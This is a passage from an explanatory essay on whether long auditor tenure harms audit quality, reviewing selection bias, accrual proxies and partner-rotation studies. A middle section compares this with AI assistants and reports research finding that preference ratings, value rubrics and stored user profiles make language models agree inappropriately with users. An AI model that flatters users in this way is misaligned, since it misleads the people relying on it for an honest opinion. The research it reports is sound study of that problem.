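The distortion is larger if the researcher studies all the companies that exist in a given year. If the troubled companies hire a new audit firm every three years, all 100 of them are always in their first three years with an auditor, along with only 20 of the careful ones. The rate for short relationships is then 8.7%.

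Selection can also hide a real decline in audit quality. Suppose familiarity does harm audits, raising the misstatement rate by 0.2 percentage points a year in every relationship. A careful company's rate climbs from 2% in the first year to 4.8% in the fifteenth. The pooled rate still starts at 6%, so long relationships look better than new ones even though audits are getting worse within each of them.

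Most studies before Singer and Zhang (2018) found better accounts where auditors had served longer, and concluded that short tenure is harmful. Singer and Zhang point out in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* that poor accounts could equally be the cause of short tenure, because companies with poor accounts may disagree with their auditors and so replace them more often.

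Bell, Causholli and Knechel studied an international audit firm's internal reviews of 265 American audits, according to a summary by IFAC, the international accountants' federation. First-year audits scored worse than later ones, but about 80% of them were audits of Arthur Andersen's former clients, and the gap disappeared without those companies. The lower scores may have come from taking over Andersen's clients rather than from having a new auditor, although dropping four-fifths of the first-year audits leaves few to compare.

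Selection could plausibly explain some of the findings about very long relationships too. *’Till Death Do Us Part* (Smith and Walton, 2024) found lower fees and better audits at companies that had never changed their auditor. A company that has kept the same auditor for decades was probably well run from the start. But the paper also found that the benefits shrink once a relationship passes 40 years. Selection doesn't easily explain that, because the group should keep looking better as troubled companies leave it.

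### Comparing each client with itself

Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, tested how much of the apparent effect of tenure comes from selection. They observed that most studies compare relationships of different lengths, although the question is how audits change during a relationship.

They first looked at how relationships begin. Clients and audit firms that went on to have long relationships already differed at the outset from short-lived pairs, in ways related to the usual measures of audit quality. Tenure cannot have caused these differences, because they came first. The early differences predicted how long the relationship would last, as in the example of careful and troubled companies.

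They then re-ran the usual statistical models with "fixed effects" for each relationship, which essentially compare every client-auditor pair only with itself. In a simple version, the researcher subtracts a pair's average quality over all its years together from each year's figure and checks whether what remains changes with tenure. A careful company with a steady 2% rate and a troubled company with a steady 10% rate both have a remainder of zero every year, so the gap between them does not affect the result. If the careful company's rate instead climbed by 0.2 points a year from 2% to 4.8%, its remainders would run from −1.4 to +1.4 points, and the researcher would recover that rise.

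Zhou and colleagues found no evidence that audit quality changes as an auditor's relationship with a client lengthens. They concluded that selection probably explains the association between tenure and quality in earlier studies, so those studies can't show that tenure makes audits better or worse. This weakens the evidence for both of the other views, especially the expertise view, because most of the earlier results linked long tenure to better audits.

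### What this comparison can miss

Comparing a pair with itself over time removes anything that stays the same, including any constant deference. If open-ended fees make an auditor accept 5% more doubtful estimates than they otherwise would, and this effect is the same every year, the comparison will show no change. The result therefore fits the idea that who pays matters more than time, but it isn't evidence for it.

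Opposite effects can also cancel out. In the earlier model, when the chance of reporting falls by 0.03 a year, quality rises until the fourth year and then declines. A straight line fitted to the first ten years falls by only about 0.004 a year, so a researcher who tested only for a steady trend would see almost nothing and miss a peak that would be useful for a company to know about.

A subtler problem is that tenure and calendar year increase together within a relationship. An audit firm hired in 2000 was in its third year when Congress tightened the rules in 2002, and in its sixth in 2005. If the new law improved its audits as much as familiarity harmed them, audit quality would look flat. Subtracting each year's average across all companies doesn't solve this, because every continuing relationship also gets a year older each year. Researchers can still detect a departure from a steady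 trend, such as a jump after the second year. But separating a steady decline caused by tenure from a steady improvement in auditing generally requires another assumption.

Fixed effects also don't help when a change in the client ends the relationship. Suppose a company's accounts deteriorate in its fifth year with an auditor, the auditor objects and the company hires another firm. The bad years that follow count as the first years of a new relationship. The pairs that reach year 15 are then a mix of those in which the client stayed honest and those in which the auditor never objected.

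The measures of quality are also weak. Researchers often count published corrections, which depend on both how many errors there are and how many are discovered. If 10% of accounts are wrong in the second year of a relationship and 40% of the errors are later discovered, the correction rate is 4%. If 16% are wrong in the twelfth year but only 25% of the errors are discovered, the rate is still 4%. The auditor's testing and the manager's inclination to commit fraud may also affect each other, so *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection* (Patterson, Smith and Tiras, 2019) models them together.

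A study can find no evidence of a change even when there was one, because misstatements are rare and even a large rise in the rate can look like chance. Among 1,000 companies, a rise from 2% to 3% means 30 misstatements instead of 20. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between two years about one time in six.

### Evidence that time still matters

If familiarity between people causes deference, the effect depends on how long the audit firm has worked with the current finance chief, and a comparison based on how long it has audited the company will mostly miss it.

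*An examination of the influence of mutual CFO/audit firm tenure* (2021) measured this overlap directly. The longer an audit firm and a finance chief had worked together, the more the company's profits depended on its managers' own estimates, and the fewer warnings the auditor gave that the company might not survive. The capture view predicts this pattern. But a thesis on chief executives, *Collaborative Tenure, Audit Committee Chair Changes, and Earnings Management*, found less inflation of profits where the chief executive and auditor had overlapped for longer. Selection could affect the results of both studies, since companies don't decide at random how long to keep their executives.

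Singer and Zhang found stronger evidence that time may matter. They studied companies that later corrected their accounts and measured how long each misstatement lasted. An error that the company caught before it reached the annual accounts counted as zero years, and an error in three consecutive annual reports counted as three. They counted the auditor's tenure only up to the year the misstatement began, so a slow discovery could not lengthen it.

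Misstatements lasted about 9.4% less time under auditors with short tenure than under those with medium tenure, and about 6.4% longer under those with long tenure. Within the first ten years, each extra year of tenure made a misstatement last about 2% longer. For an error that would otherwise last two years, that is only about two weeks per extra year, or nearly five months after nine extra years. The effect of extra years was not significant after the tenth.

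This design prevents the length of the misstatement from affecting tenure, but it still compares different companies. Companies with long-serving auditors may be larger and more complicated, which could make their errors harder to find. Singer and Zhang acknowledge that they cannot rule out such unmeasured differences. They also couldn't tell whether the company, the auditor or a regulator started each correction.

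Singer and Zhang's test on Andersen's clients deals with part of the problem, because those companies had to change auditor whatever the state of their accounts. They matched former clients whose misstatements began in 2000 or 2001 and continued past the forced change with companies whose misstatements began at the same time but that kept their auditor. The misstatements of Andersen's former clients ended significantly sooner.

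This is good evidence that a fresh look helps, but it tests a change of auditor, not a gradual decline. Even an auditor in its third year with a client might miss something a newcomer would see. The new firms also had an unusual reason to be thorough, because Andersen's work was known to be suspect.

A rival account is that longer relationships improve audits. In *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, Cheynel and Zhou (2024) estimated a model of audit firms competing for clients over many years. In their model, longer tenure makes audits cheaper to produce, which raises their quality and lowers the fees. Clients are then less likely to misstate their accounts and more likely to keep the firm. Because long relationships lead to better accounts and good audits also prolong relationships, simply comparing long and short relationships would mix the two effects. But if the effect of tenure were large,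 audits should get better within each relationship, and a different Zhou, working with Weber and Wen, found no evidence of that.

### Whether people's ratings teach models to agree

According to the third view, AI assistants are deferential because of their training. If companies train a model on ratings that favour agreement, it learns to agree with everybody, including new users.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the answers people prefer are more agreeable. They used three public collections of people's choices between answers to the same request. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, paid workers chose the answer they would find more helpful if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted between two answers, usually from different models. In Community Alignment,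 people in five countries chose among four answers, and the study split each choice into pairs. A language model scored how agreeable each answer was, on a scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing the user's claim.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
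| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap (more minus less) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap when the user made a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall gaps are modest, and some of the preference for agreement is harmless, because people reasonably prefer an answer that confirms something true. The gaps shrink when only inappropriate agreement is counted. Preferred answers contained it more often than rejected ones by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

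The figure of +23.4 is the main exception. When users made an invalid claim about morals or other people, those in Chatbot Arena strongly preferred the answer that went along with it, while those in Community Alignment slightly preferred the answer that didn't. So what a model could learn depends on whom the company asks and what it asks them to do.

These results don't rule out human ratings as a cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the ratings without training any model on them. They suggest that a model could learn a general habit of agreeing even from ratings that reward agreement mostly when the user is right. A small preference for agreement could also grow during training, because training uses a very large number of examples.

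### Training a model against a list of values

Companies increasingly replace human judges with a second language model that follows a rubric, a written list of what counts as a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a rubric written to encourage a good quality, such as supportiveness, could also encourage undue agreement.

In one study, researchers started from about 3,600 values previously identified in real conversations with AI assistants, and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then asked a model to write a rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

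For each value they also wrote a rubric that suppressed it. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, each against one rubric. In every round the model wrote several answers to a prompt and the judge scored them. If the scores were 4, 6 and 8, training made the answer that scored 8 more likely and the answer that scored 4 less likely. A copy trained with a neutral judge served as the baseline.

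They tested each copy on 3,328 messages in which a user makes a doubtful claim. In one, a student has built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic and, three days before the deadline, asks whether the approach is right. The copies saw no notes about the user.

Copies trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, against 36.93% for copies trained to suppress it and 37.89% for the neutral copy. The difference between emphasising and suppressing a value was 2.95 percentage points, or about 98 of the 3,328 messages. It had the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It also grew with training, from 0.34 points after 10 rounds to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, with no sign that it had stopped growing.

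The experiment shows that a reasonable-sounding rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but it doesn't show how often that happens. When the researchers picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. They trained only one small model, and companies that train larger ones may use methods that weaken the effect. Even the copies trained to suppress these values agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time, so most of the sycophancy was present whichever rubric they used.

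### Training and memory together

The strongest form of the third view, that a user's history has no effect of its own, is wrong for AI assistants. If the same model answers the same question with and without notes about the user, training can't explain a difference between the answers, because the weights are identical. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a short profile of the user, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, though the increase ranged from 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points.

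That range supports a weaker form of the view, that how much the history affects a model depends on its training. The models received the same profiles and questions, so the differences between them must come from how their developers built and trained them. Even with no profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. A user who wants an independent opinion may therefore gain more by choosing a different model than by deleting notes.

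Records of real conversations are much harder to interpret than these experiments. If the teacher's assistant agrees with her more in December than in March, her stored notes may be the cause, but the company may also have replaced the model in between. People who like being agreed with may also keep using an agreeable assistant while others stop. Long-standing users would then receive more agreement than new ones, even if the assistant never changed how it treated each person.

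## Does audit quality fall as an auditor stays?

Outsiders seldom learn what an auditor missed, so studies of tenure rely on proxies, measurable things that should change when audit quality changes. Other factors also affect every proxy, which explains much of the disagreement among the studies.

### Accruals as a sign of a lenient audit

The most common proxy for audit quality uses accruals, the part of a company's profit that did not arrive as cash during the year. A toy maker that ships goods in December and gets paid in February counts the sale in December's profit. Many accruals are estimates, so managers who want a higher profit can skew them. Researchers estimate the accruals that a company's ordinary business should produce and call the remainder discretionary accruals. A large remainder may mean that managers manipulated the profit and the auditor let them.

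Lin (林, 2005), in *會計師任期會影響盈餘品質嗎？* ("Does auditor tenure affect earnings quality?"), applied a standard formula to Taiwanese companies:

discretionary accruals = total accruals − [φ0 + φ1 × (growth in sales − growth in unpaid customer bills) + φ2 × property and equipment]

Total accruals are profit minus cash from operations. The researcher estimates φ0, φ1 and φ2 from a group of comparable companies, so the estimates describe what is normal. The researcher also divides every amount by the company's total assets so that large and small companies can be compared.

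Suppose a company has assets of 1,000, a profit of 80 and operating cash flow of 50, so its total accruals are 30. Its sales grew by 100, its unpaid customer bills grew by 20, and it owns property and equipment worth 400. If φ0 is zero, φ1 is 0.10 and φ2 is −0.05, its ordinary business should produce accruals of 0.10 × (100 − 20) − 0.05 × 400 = −12. (φ2 is negative because wear on equipment lowers profit without using cash.) The discretionary part is 30 − (−12) = 42, or 4.2% of assets.

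The formula doesn't show where the 42 came from. Managers may have exaggerated their estimates or signed an unusually large contract in December. Managers sometimes want to hide profit too, so many studies use the absolute value, which makes −42 as suspicious as +42.

Discretionary accruals vary widely between companies for honest reasons. Their absolute value averaged 7.45% of assets in Lin's Taiwanese sample and 19.2% in the Australian sample of *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025), where companies reported a loss in more than two-thirds of the years studied. If a lenient auditor lets managers add 0.5% of assets to profit, a company that earns 5% of its assets overstates its profit by a tenth. Investors would care about that, but 0.5% is about a fifteenth of the Taiwanese average and a fortieth of the Australian one, so detecting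 it takes a very large sample.

The auditor is also only partly responsible for abnormal accruals, because managers prepare the accounts and the auditor can only restrain them. Singer and Zhang cite an earlier paper that called abnormal accruals a noisy measure of earnings quality and an even noisier measure of audit quality.

### Restatements, warnings and internal reviews

A restatement is firmer evidence, because the company has admitted that its earlier accounts were wrong. But a low number of restatements can mean either good audits or undiscovered errors. Australia also has no comparable data on restatements, which is partly why Biswas and colleagues relied on accruals.

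Another proxy is the going-concern opinion, a warning in the audit report that the company may not survive. Managers dislike these warnings because they can frighten lenders and suppliers, but the auditor decides whether to give one. Failing to warn about a plainly struggling company is a fairly direct sign of deference. The proxy applies only to struggling companies, though, and more warnings are not always better, because some companies that receive one survive.

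Companies can also dismiss an auditor who warns them. Biswas and colleagues describe older studies in which companies that switched audit firms were more likely to get a clean opinion from the new one, a practice called opinion shopping. If warnings end relationships, many of the auditors who stay with a struggling client for a long time will be ones who never gave a warning. Warnings would then seem to become rarer with tenure even if no auditor's behavior had changed.

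A review of the auditor's working papers is the most direct proxy for audit quality. Bell, Causholli and Knechel's *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* (2015) uses an audit firm's internal reviews. It measures quality by the number of deficiencies reviewers found across 55 activities in each audit, and by an overall grade. Reviewers can see whether the team did its job even when the accounts turned out fine. But the grades were matters of judgement, the reviews covered a single firm, and the sample contained a disproportionate number of risky audits.

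### Weaker audits in the early years

Most studies of audit firm tenure found worse results when the auditor was new. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, compared clients of the six largest audit firms, matched by industry and size. Companies whose auditor had served two or three years did worse on two proxies for reporting quality than those whose auditor had served four to eight. Companies whose auditor had served nine years or more did no worse than the four-to-eight-year group.

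Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) also found better earnings quality at companies with longer audit relationships. Singer and Zhang's review of this research lists similar results for other measures of audit quality. Companies with shorter audit relationships had more restatements and more fraudulent reporting, and their auditors were less likely to give a warning just before a company went bankrupt.

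Since several proxies agree, noise in the accruals measure is unlikely to explain the pattern. But selection could, since a troubled company's accounts look bad on every proxy. Company age causes a similar problem. A company that listed three years ago can't have had an auditor for more than three years as a listed company, and young companies often grow fast and have erratic accruals. If a study ignores age, the effect of being a young company may look like the effect of having a new auditor.

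Biswas and colleagues studied 3,192 listed Australian companies from 2004 to 2023, covering 25,756 company-years. By law, an audit partner could serve a company for at most five years in a row. When a company changed its audit firm, its accruals were worse in the first year than in the next four. When it kept the firm and only the partner changed, accruals stayed about the same over the new partner's term, whether or not the law had forced the change.

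This suggests that much of the valuable knowledge about a client is held in the firm's files and by its staff, rather than by the partner in charge. It fits BDO's claim that a new audit firm has far more to learn than a new partner from the same firm. The first-year weakness was also greater for smaller audit firms, smaller clients and less experienced partners.

However, companies' accounts were also better in the second to fifth years after they changed audit firms than in the old firm's last year. The new auditor may have been stricter. But companies choose when to switch, and if many switch in an unusually bad year, their accounts would improve afterwards under any auditor.

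Lin's results suggest that partners may improve as well. The sample covers 888 Taiwanese companies and 5,260 company-years between 1990 and 2001, before partner rotation became compulsory there, so it includes long relationships. Two partners from the same firm had to sign each report. For each additional year the same pair stayed, absolute discretionary accruals fell by about 0.09% of assets. Over ten years that is about 0.9% of assets, or about an eighth of their average level.

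Accruals that raised profit became smaller only after a partner had served more than five years, which is when rotation rules assume audit quality starts to fall. This research later appeared as Chen, Lin and Lin (2008).

### Signs of a later decline

The best-known evidence for a decline comes from Australia before partners had to rotate. Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit partner tenure and audit quality*, found that auditors were less likely to give struggling companies a going-concern warning if the partner had served for a long time. They also found some evidence that these partners' clients tended to land just above an earnings benchmark, such as avoiding a loss or beating last year's profit. When an unusual number of companies just clear a benchmark, it suggests that managers adjusted the figures and the auditors did not object.

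Carey and Simnett found no link between long partner tenure and abnormal accruals. They did find a decline in audit quality, but according to Biswas and colleagues, it occurred only at audit firms outside the six largest.

Using Taiwanese data, Chi and Huang (2005) concluded in *Discretionary Accruals, Audit-Firm Tenure and Audit-Partner Tenure* that familiarity with a client improves earnings quality at first but that "excessive familiarity" lowers it. Clients of the five largest audit firms gained more from the early years because their auditors learned faster.

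In Bell and colleagues' study of 265 US audits, quality also rose after the first year and then declined somewhat. IFAC's *Impacts of Audit Firm Tenure and Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services* reports that the decline came entirely from clients not listed on a stock market.

| | Publicly held clients | Privately held clients |
|---|---|---|
| After the first year | Quality rises slowly | Quality rises quickly |
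| Very long tenure | Best scores, significantly above the first year only after 13 years | Quality falls back to the first-year level |
| Change in the chance of a high-quality audit if the client also buys other services | +7 pp | −18 pp |

The last row shows the same split between public and private companies in a case where the auditor has more to lose, because it also provides other services. Public companies have outside investors who can sue and regulators who can investigate, while a private company may have neither. The table is consistent with the argument that outside pressure keeps a long-serving auditor honest.

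But the numbers behind it are small. Of the 265 audits, 120 were first-year audits, mostly of Arthur Andersen's former clients. The other 145 cover every later year, from the second to beyond the thirteenth, for both kinds of client.

American charities and other not-for-profits also have no shareholders. In *Audit Partner Tenure and Internal Control Reporting Quality*, Fitzgerald, Omer and Thompson studied how auditors reported weaknesses in the controls that protect large not-for-profits from error and theft. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) lists their paper among those finding that audit quality falls the longer a partner stays with a client.

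### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they measure audit quality in different ways. *Mandatory audit firm rotation and audit quality* (Jackson, Moldrich and Roebuck, 2008) found that auditors became more willing to give going-concern warnings as firm tenure lengthened, but that discretionary accruals did not change. Carey and Simnett also found a change in warnings and none in accruals. Any effect of tenure should appear more clearly in auditors' own decisions than in accruals, which managers prepare, so a study that uses only accruals can easily miss it.

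However, one study found that warnings became less common with long partner tenure, while the other found that they became more common with long firm tenure. Both findings can be true. A firm that has audited a mining company for twenty years may know how such companies fail, but a partner who has worked with the same finance director for ten years may find it hard to warn that her company could fail.

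Firm tenure and partner tenure are hard to separate because they lengthen together. Lin divided firm tenure into the partner's years and the remaining years. If a firm has served for twelve years and its partner for five, the remainder is seven. Absolute accruals were smaller when either part was longer, which is hard to reconcile with Carey and Simnett's result for partners.

Part of that difference may come from Taiwanese law, which lets investors sue individual audit partners but not audit firms. A partner whose own money is at risk has as much reason to resist the client in the tenth year as in the first. Lin warned that the results may not hold where partners face a different risk of being sued.

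Yet Chi and Huang found a late decline in the same country, under the same law and with the same type of proxy, so legal differences can't be the whole explanation. Small choices in the analysis can also change the result. Lin measured partner tenure both as the years served by the longer-serving partner and as the years the two partners had signed together. Profit-raising accruals shrank significantly with tenure only on the first measure.

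Several of the declines in audit quality late in a relationship appear where outside scrutiny is weak, as with Bell's private clients and the smaller audit firms in Carey and Simnett's data. Singer and Zhang describe an American study by Davis, Soo and Trompeter (2009) that found worse audits in both the early and the late years of a relationship, but only before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The link Singer and Zhang found between long tenure and slow discovery of errors also weakened after the act but did not disappear. Decline under weak scrutiny is probably the most useful pattern in the research, but it has exceptions. In Lin's data, partners at smaller firms became stricter over time about accruals that lowered profit, while those at the largest firms did not change.

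How researchers group the years also affects what they can find. Johnson and colleagues put all auditors with nine or more years into one group. If audits got worse only after year 20, and a fifth of the group had stayed that long, a 10% fall in those auditors' quality would lower the group's average by only 2%.

Singer and Zhang may also have distorted their results by excluding 2,318 of their original 9,422 misstatements because the company had changed auditor while its accounts were still wrong. A long misstatement is more likely than a short one to overlap with a change of auditor. If companies with new auditors are also more likely to change again soon, the study lost more long misstatements from the short-tenure group than from the long-tenure group, which would make new auditors look quicker at finding errors than they were. This would not affect their separate comparison for Andersen's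 former clients in the same way, because it includes companies that changed auditor during the misstatement.

*Change or not to change?* (2026), a conference paper, covers companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest on the London Stock Exchange, from 2015 to 2019. It found no significant link between firm tenure and accruals, and no harm when tenure passes five or ten years. This is weak evidence because the paper uses raw accruals rather than absolute ones. If one company inflates its profit by 5% of assets and another hides 5%, their average is zero, the same as for two honest companies. The sample is also small for such a noisy proxy, at most about 500 company-years.

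### How large a late decline could be

The earlier model of DeAngelo's definition gives a rough idea of how large a decline to look for. At its break-even rate of decline, about 2.1 percentage points a year, an auditor would reveal about 76% of misstatements on average in years 4 to 8 and about 59% in years 9 to 21.

Johnson and colleagues compared roughly these two periods and found no decline. Their proxies don't measure the share of misstatements an auditor reveals, but a fall that large should show up to some extent in the accounts unless selection hid it. Bell and colleagues found that audits of public companies scored best when the auditor had stayed more than 13 years, and Zhou and colleagues found no change when they compared each relationship only with itself over time. A steady decline of that size therefore seems unlikely at the average listed company.

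Where researchers have found a decline in audit quality at listed companies, it is modest. The average misstatement in Singer and Zhang's sample affected about 1.2 years of annual accounts, and misstatements lasted 6.4%, or about four weeks, longer under auditors with at least 11 years of service. Long tenure was also associated with larger misstatements. The decline may matter more at private companies, where the auditor appears to lose all the improvement made after the first year, but that estimate depends on a few dozen audits.

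The evidence on partners is strongest for short terms. Biswas and colleagues found no pattern over five years. Neither did Gipper and colleagues, whose American data could have revealed a yearly change in absolute discretionary accruals of 0.09% of assets, about the change Lin found in Taiwan. Any decline within five years is either smaller than that or in something accruals don't measure.

The evidence on partners who stay longer is old and contradictory. Carey and Simnett found that quality eventually fell, as did Chi and Huang, but Lin found that it rose. New data can't easily settle the matter because, as Biswas and colleagues point out, researchers can't observe a sixth year where the law limits partners to five. The doubt is greatest for smaller audit firms, where Carey and Simnett found the decline in Australia.

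A rise in rare disasters is even harder to detect than a rise in ordinary misstatements. If long tenure doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophic fraud from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a study of 2,000 company-years would find, on average, four cases instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No study of ordinary companies is large enough to rule out that long tenure makes another Enron more likely.

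## What compulsory rotation of auditors has done

In studies of tenure, it is hard to separate the effect of a long relationship from the reasons it lasted. Compulsory rotation avoids much of this problem because the date of the change is fixed in advance. For example, an American partner who took over the audit of a hotel chain in 2008 had to leave after the 2012 audit, whether the accounts were clean or doubtful.

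Voluntary changes of auditor tend to follow trouble. Gipper and colleagues used confidential American data and found that, in the year before a company replaced its audit firm, it was about 4.5 percentage points more likely than otherwise to announce that earlier accounts were wrong, against an average of 5.9%. When a partner left a client before the five-year limit without an obvious reason such as retirement, official inspectors were about 14 points more likely to find a severe deficiency in that partner's last audit. Audit firms apparently remove some partners after bad work, so even an average successor would look like an improvement.

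A compulsory change still combines several effects. The client gets an auditor with a fresh view but loses one who knows the business, so if audit quality doesn't change, these two effects may have cancelled out. The rule also affects the years without a change of auditor, because the auditor and the client know the end date from the start.

Suppose an auditor without a term limit reveals 60% of misstatements every year. Under a five-year limit, each auditor reveals 70% in each of the first four years and 80% in the last, because a successor will soon read the file. A researcher who compares only one auditor's last year with the next auditor's first will see the share revealed fall from 80% to 70% and may blame the rule, although audits are better in every year than they were without it.

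### Partner rotation in the United States

Gipper and colleagues used records that the PCAOB collects for its inspections. The records name the partner in charge of each audit, a name American companies did not have to disclose until 2017. The sample covers 17,903 yearly audits of 3,333 companies between 2008 and 2014, all by six large audit firms. These companies made up about 85% of the American stock market's value. A company got a new partner from the same audit firm 3,852 times, of which 2,385 were at the five-year limit and 1,467 were before it.

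For most measures, the researchers compared each company with itself at different points in its audit partner's term, allowing separately for the calendar year and for how long the audit firm had served. Besides accruals, they examined restatements, going-concern warnings, reports of weak financial controls, two scores that estimate the risk of fraud, and inspection results. None of these got worse as the partner's term went on.

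Only announcements of restatements changed clearly. They became about 0.5 percentage points less likely with each year the partner stayed, so they were most common just after a change. This suggests that a new partner helps to uncover old errors. Biswas and colleagues report that Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017) found the same in a smaller American sample. But the accounts that the new partner approved were no less likely to need correcting later, and Gipper and colleagues concluded that there was little support for the idea that a fresh look brings benefits.

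The inspection results are less reassuring than the rest. PCAOB inspectors had examined only about 1,560 of the audits, and found deficiencies in 34% of those. The deficiency rate rose by an estimated 0.5 percentage points with each year a partner stayed, but the data are also consistent with a rise of roughly 9 points between the first and fifth years. The audit firms' own reviewers found major deficiencies in 8.8% of the audits they checked, and this rate rose by about 0.8 points a year. Chance alone would produce a trend that large about one time in eleven. Gipper and colleagues acknowledged that this second rise could be a sign of declining audit quality but urged caution.

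In a smaller study, Kuang, Li, Sherwood and Whited searched 1.3 million company filings and found 171 cases where a company said its audit partner had left because of the five-year limit. They found no improvement after the change and some evidence that misstatements became more likely in the first year or years, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020). They too urged caution, because misstatements are rare and the sample was small.

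### What a new partner costs

Gipper and colleagues also had data on how many hours each audit took. The table shows how the average audit differed from one in the partner's third year.

| Year of the partner's term | Fee for the same hours | Total audit hours | Lead partner's own hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4% | +2.2% | +2.8% |
| 2 | −0.4% | +0.9% | +1.4% |
| 4 | +0.8% | −0.6% | −4.6% |
| 5 | +0.7% | +0.3% | −15.5% |

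The clearest differences are in the first year and in the last two, when the partner's own hours fell. A typical client in the sample paid $1.35 million for 6,530 hours of work, so a new partner meant about 140 extra hours and a discount of about $19,000. Clients seem to use the change of partner to bargain for lower fees. In cities where audit firms competed hard, the first-year discount was 1.6%, while elsewhere it was too small to distinguish from zero. The firms recovered the money over the rest of the term, as fees rose gradually and hours fell.

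Sharma, Tanyi and Litt (2016) reached the opposite conclusion about fees, finding that American companies paid significantly more after a compulsory partner change. Companies also published their audit reports later. But Sharma and colleagues did not know when partners had actually changed. According to Gipper and colleagues, they took companies that had recently switched audit firms and assumed that each partner then served exactly five years. In the PCAOB's records, 38% of partner changes came early, so many of the assumed dates were probably wrong. The two studies' fee results may also differ partly because Sharma and colleagues found larger effects outside the four biggest audit firms, and the PCAOB sample contains few such firms.

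The partner's own hours fall in the fifth year, but this may not be a sign of slackening, because records from 2008 to 2011 show that the combined hours of all partners on an audit rose by about 2.5% in the final year. Gipper and colleagues think the successor had already started work, which they call "shadowing". It appears only at larger clients, where all partners together spent about 4% more time in the last year and the new lead partner then needed no extra hours in the first. At smaller clients, the new partner spent nearly 6% more time in the first year.

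Interviews support this explanation. According to Biswas and colleagues, Dodgson and colleagues (2020) spoke to 20 American partners and learned that five of the largest firms introduce the next partner to the client before the change, though the newcomer makes no decisions on the audit. Gipper told CPA Practice Advisor that this kind of preparation is a likely reason the fresh look brings so little benefit.

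Shadowing preserves knowledge of the client, but it makes the successor's view less fresh. A successor who spends a year beside the outgoing partner hears why the managers' estimates are reasonable from the person who accepted them. The American results therefore show the effect of rotation when a large firm prepares carefully for it. A successor who had not shadowed the outgoing partner might do better or worse.

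The Australian study by Biswas and colleagues also covers small audit firms, which can less easily afford to pay two partners at once. If shadowing were hiding a dip in quality after a partner change, the dip should appear at these firms. Of the study's 9,408 changes of partner, 1,573 came at the five-year limit, 5,167 came earlier within the same firm, and 2,668 were cases in which the client changed firm. Biswas and colleagues found no dip after changes within a firm, whatever the firm's size. However, they measured quality only by accruals, which are too noisy to rule out a small dip.

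Gipper and colleagues caution that their results are associations, because audit firms choose which partner takes over which client, even though the law sets the date. They also note that the results do not show that five years is the best term, because a longer one might have worked just as well. The journal version, *On the economics of mandatory audit partner rotation and tenure* (2021), reaches the same main conclusions.

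### Working for a successor who will look

The Chinese evidence is more favourable to rotation, and it uses a better measure, audit adjustments, which are corrections that the auditor gets the client to make before it publishes its accounts. If managers draft a profit of 100 and the auditor insists that they write down unsold stock by 8, the company publishes a profit of 92. An adjustment shows that the auditor both found a problem and refused to let it pass, which are the two parts of DeAngelo's definition of audit quality.

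China's Ministry of Finance collects data on these adjustments. Lennox, Wu and Zhang used the data for listed companies from 2006 to 2010 in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), according to Biswas and colleagues. Adjustments were more frequent in the departing partner's last year before a compulsory change and in the successor's first year.

A fresh look could explain the rise in the first year, but not the rise in the last year, when the partner had also audited the company the year before. Lennox and colleagues suggest that departing partners want to avoid being embarrassed when a successor finds their mistakes, as John Biggs had predicted for departing firms.

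Growing expertise could also explain part of the rise, since partners know a client best at the end of their term. But expertise alone would predict fewer adjustments in a new partner's first year, and Lennox and colleagues found more. Shadowing is harder to rule out, because if the successor is already present in the final year, two partners may find more errors than one would. Adjustments also depend on the client's draft accounts. If managers test a new partner with more aggressive estimates, adjustments will rise even if the published accounts are no better.

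If departing partners correct more because someone is about to check their work, they could presumably have corrected more in earlier years too. The benefit then comes from expecting a check, and there are other ways to create that expectation besides replacing the partner. A loan officer who expects a colleague to take over a file may feel the same pressure.

It is unclear why American partners show no such improvement in their last year. They may be less exposed to public blame, because American audit reports did not name partners during the years studied, as Chinese reports do. American firms also involve the successor in the last audit, so a successor who later found fault with it would partly be criticising their own work. Or American partners may improve in ways the study could not detect. Gipper and colleagues had no data on adjustments, and an extra correction made before publication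 might leave little trace in accruals or restatements.

### When the whole firm must leave

Few countries have kept mandatory audit firm rotation long enough for researchers to study its effects. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, reports that Spain, Greece and the Czech Republic introduced the rule and soon abandoned it, and that South Korea, which had required partners to rotate since 2001, added a rule for firms in 2006 and dropped it after 2010.

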